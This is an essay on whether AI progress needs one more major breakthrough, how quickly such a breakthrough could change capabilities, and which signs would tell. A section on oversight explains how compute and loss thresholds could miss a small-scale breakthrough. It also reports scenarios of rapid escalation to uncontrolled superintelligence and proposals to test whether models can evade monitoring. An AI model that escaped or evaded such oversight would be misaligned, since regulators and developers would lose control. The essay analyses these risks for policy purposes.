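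Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that AI's ability to produce a paradigm shift remains unproven. Jeannot thinks models have an advantage because they have read every discipline and can connect distant fields, but warns that relying on them could make research more uniform. This year's mathematical discoveries show that models can put known tools to unexpected use, which may be enough to produce the next breakthrough. Attention was already three years old when Google's researchers built the transformer around it. If the next breakthrough is likewise a neglected idea in the existing literature, a model could find it by reading widely and testing ideas well.

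One way to test this would be to train a model only on text from before the transformer, give it the computers and benchmarks of 2017, and ask it to improve machine translation. Producing a better-tuned LSTM would be ordinary progress, but if the model dropped the LSTM's word-by-word processing and kept attention, it would have found at least one breakthrough that took people three years to reach.

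## If a breakthrough comes, how fast would it change what AI can do?

Even if someone could predict when the next breakthrough will come, they still wouldn't know how quickly it would change AI. A new technique might take years to have a large effect, as the transformer did, or it might make existing models generally intelligent within weeks.

### Tyre's two cases

Eliezer Yudkowsky has guessed that superintelligence is zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, thinks the difference between zero and one is enormous.

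If developers already have every technique they need, each new model would work a little more independently than the last, progressing from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer, a senior developer and eventually a great researcher. The last stages might take only months or weeks inside one company, but the progress would still be continuous. Building these models would also require an expensive industrial process, which governments could monitor and restrict.

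If language models lack one idea, perhaps a way to revise their concepts as they gain experience, they will keep improving at many things but won't be able to do open-ended research until somebody thinks of that idea and tries it. The first version might be as crude as GPT-2 was compared with later language models, but it would already have the encyclopaedic knowledge, huge working memory and superhuman speed of current models. Tyre thinks the world could then go from useful but limited tools to an uncontrolled superintelligence in hours or days.

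The more a new system differs from today's models, the less it could reuse from them. A method that lets a transformer keep learning after release would leave most of the model's knowledge in place. A replacement for the transformer would have to learn most of that knowledge again, though it could use the same chips and data, or include a language model as a component. The most sudden change might therefore come from a fairly small addition to language models, while a research programme as different as Gary Marcus's would probably start more slowly.

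### Do new techniques start weak?

One reader replied to Tyre that somebody usually invents a poor version of a new technique first, and others then improve it in steps. The reader gave the example of reasoning. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 but didn't release o1-preview until September 2024. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023.

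The released models also improved in steps. IT之家 reports that on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the full o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points above it. But o3 came out only seven months after o1-preview. At the earlier pace of about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's own index, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three years, if the two versions are comparable. OpenAI's researchers had almost two years' warning of these gains, much more than anyone else.

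Other examples are harder to interpret. In a debate about AI timelines, one participant estimated that the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion was four or five handicap stones stronger than the best Go programs of four years earlier, and considered this ordinary progress. Another objected that this was only AlphaGo's first version. The transformer's original translation results imply anything from no saving in computation to a saving of more than 300-fold, depending on the languages and the method of comparison.

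The reader who replied to Tyre gave about a 10% chance that a big breakthrough, made over about a month, would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level. The reader gave roughly another 40%, with great uncertainty, to a milder possibility in which very powerful AI arrives while progress is unusually fast because methods shifted within the past year. If these outcomes don't overlap, that leaves about a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives without either. These are one person's guesses, but a 10% chance of something close to what Tyre fears is not very reassuring.

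Gradual improvement can also produce sudden changes in what AI can do, so a sudden change doesn't prove that an idea was missing. OpenAI tracks its models' average loss on code they have not trained on. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%. When a later model reached 0.76, or 47%, it started solving open problems in mathematics one after another. thezvi doubts this shows that the lower loss caused the jump, since many other things were improving at the same time. Still, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so new abilities could appear unexpectedly even if no idea is missing.

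### Would progress resume where it stopped?

Scott Alexander predicts that if scaling language models stops working, the leading laboratories will spend a few confused months trying new paradigms that they already have "lying around". Once one works, he expects scaling to continue from where it stopped, at about the same rate. He bases this on his reading of history, in which earlier paradigms took over when their predecessors could no longer efficiently turn more computation into better results.

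If he is right, a stall would only delay progress. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If it stayed flat for six months and then resumed rising at the same rate, it would gain 35 points in three years instead of 42.

But a new technique could start ahead of or behind the point where the old one stopped. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year during a two-year stall, the new technique could use 16 times as much as the old one did when the stall began, which might put it well ahead. It could also start behind, because nobody would have had time to refine it.

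ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, which is the obvious evidence for a longer delay. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that laboratories could now quickly give a new technique all the computation it needs. For example, Reflection pre-trained Beam with about 6,000 times as much GPU time as Google used for its largest transformer in 2017, and on much faster chips.

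However, scaling up doesn't explain the whole delay. GPT-3 was already very large in 2020, but it followed instructions poorly until OpenAI trained it on human preferences. At least part of the last two years of the delay therefore went into making language models useful, which more chips alone would not have done.

The *International AI Safety Report* adds that some new methods show little benefit in small experiments, so a laboratory may have to pay for a large one to find out whether they work. Developers also have to fit a new method to their existing hardware, software and conventions. This matters most when replacing the transformer, which succeeded partly because it suited GPUs so well. If a new design used the same chips only a tenth as efficiently, Beam's 6,000-fold advantage in GPU time would fall to 600-fold.

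Reasoning models avoided most of these problems because they used existing transformers. OpenAI released o1-preview about 15 months after its first convincing results. Roughly a year later, all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A method of continual learning that worked on existing models might spread as quickly, but a new architecture would probably take longer.

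OpenAI's record is the best test of Alexander's claim. Its pre-training loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its models kept getting better because of reasoning. OpenAI had another technique ready, as Alexander would expect. But he thinks laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works, and OpenAI had been working on reasoning since at least mid-2023, before worries about scaling were widespread. Progress also sped up instead of resuming at the old rate, since reasoning models improved faster than others on most of Epoch AI's measures.

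Pre-training then recovered too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. The estimate rests on only 13 models, and thezvi reports Toby Ord's concern that the way OpenAI measured the loss might explain the shape of the curve. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work.

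So text prediction could apparently still improve, even though it seemed to have stalled for almost three years. This supports Alexander's advice to extrapolate from current progress, but it doesn't show what would happen if every available method stalled at once.

### What oversight would miss

If AI needs no further breakthrough, regulators can learn a lot by watching large training runs, which need big data centres that are hard to hide. A threshold for computation or loss could determine which runs to inspect. But if progress depends mostly on one new idea, a researcher might find it in an experiment far below the threshold.

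Reasoning shows how this could happen. Bengio and colleagues noted that its benefits had come largely without larger training runs. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 rather than the more capable o3, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902). OpenAI proposed such limits in November, but it acknowledges that reasoning doesn't lower the loss and wants to combine the limits with other measurements.

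Limits on computation have a similar weakness. backslashN thinks it is bad news for many proposed international agreements that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. But as algorithms improve, smaller clusters become large enough. If better algorithms keep cutting the required computation sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. At current prices, that would cost about $4 million instead of $140 million. A single breakthrough might bring the same reduction much sooner.

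Limiting large runs could also make a later jump bigger. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that one of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pre-training is that companies might use the time to find better training methods. They could then use all of them in the first run after the limit rose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) says that Anthropic's own six-week postponement doesn't cover smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay. If one idea is missing, somebody would probably find it through such research.

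Other proposals depend less on the size of a training run. Kaplan suggests testing what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and having companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally. OpenAI's first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

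Amodei also wants independent assessors inside companies, with the same access as employees. This would help most if a single idea makes the difference, because outsiders are unlikely to hear of it. Anthropic, for example, kept the details of what was speeding up its research out of METR's published assessment. An assessor at OpenAI in mid-2023 could have learned about its work on reasoning more than a year before the public did. Pachocki says he and a colleague spent the night after the first results at the office, wondering how to alert people to what the results meant. Some breakthroughs are harder to recognise, and an assessor at Google in 2017 might have seen the transformer as just a better translation system.

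Monitoring large training runs would still be useful if new techniques start weak, because somebody would have to scale up the first version before it became very dangerous. That would give regulators another chance to notice it.

### Signs to watch for

Several observations could help tell Tyre's two cases apart:

| What to watch | Evidence that nothing is missing | Evidence that an idea is missing |
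|---|---|---|
| Learning at work | Agents improve over months in a job, using existing methods such as notes and search | Developers still have to train models for each new kind of work |
| Weak abilities | They improve along with the strong ones | They hardly change over several generations of models |
| Large gains | More computation and many small improvements explain them | One new method explains most of a gain |
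| Long periods without a new technique | Progress stays fast | Progress slows until a new technique arrives |
| Competing companies | Those with similar resources get similar results | One pulls far ahead until others learn its method |

Dwarkesh (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories' spending suggests models lack some of people's ability to learn at work. Laboratories pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Dwarkesh accepts that teaching a common skill once can be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. A better test would be software that only one company uses, because no developer would have trained a model on it.

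The evidence is mixed on whether abilities that lag behind can catch up quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor at controlling a simulated robot, which suggests that they can. But when models designed AI tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of the tests useful, even though the models' time horizons on checkable tasks had reached 27 hours. If the next few generations also fail to design useful tests while their time horizons keep growing, the case for a missing idea will be stronger.

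*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* predicted that reaching AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning, preferably including one in continual learning. No publicly known technique from 2025 or 2026 clearly meets that standard, yet progress has sped up. This favours the view that AI needs no further breakthrough, unless companies have kept one secret. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, holds that view in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He expected large gains from improving reasoning with more computation, better data and more efficient algorithms.

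Competing companies provide another small piece of evidence. Microsoft says its MAI-2 base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so Microsoft could get similar pre-training results at least up to that level. OpenAI's newer models have since moved ahead, and it isn't clear whether Microsoft could match them with more computation or would need to learn a new method.

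Outsiders may also misread these signs, mistaking a general acceleration for the effect of one major advance, because companies don't release all their models. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's progress could look like one jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, if only the public models are counted. With the unreleased models included, it looks like a sustained acceleration.
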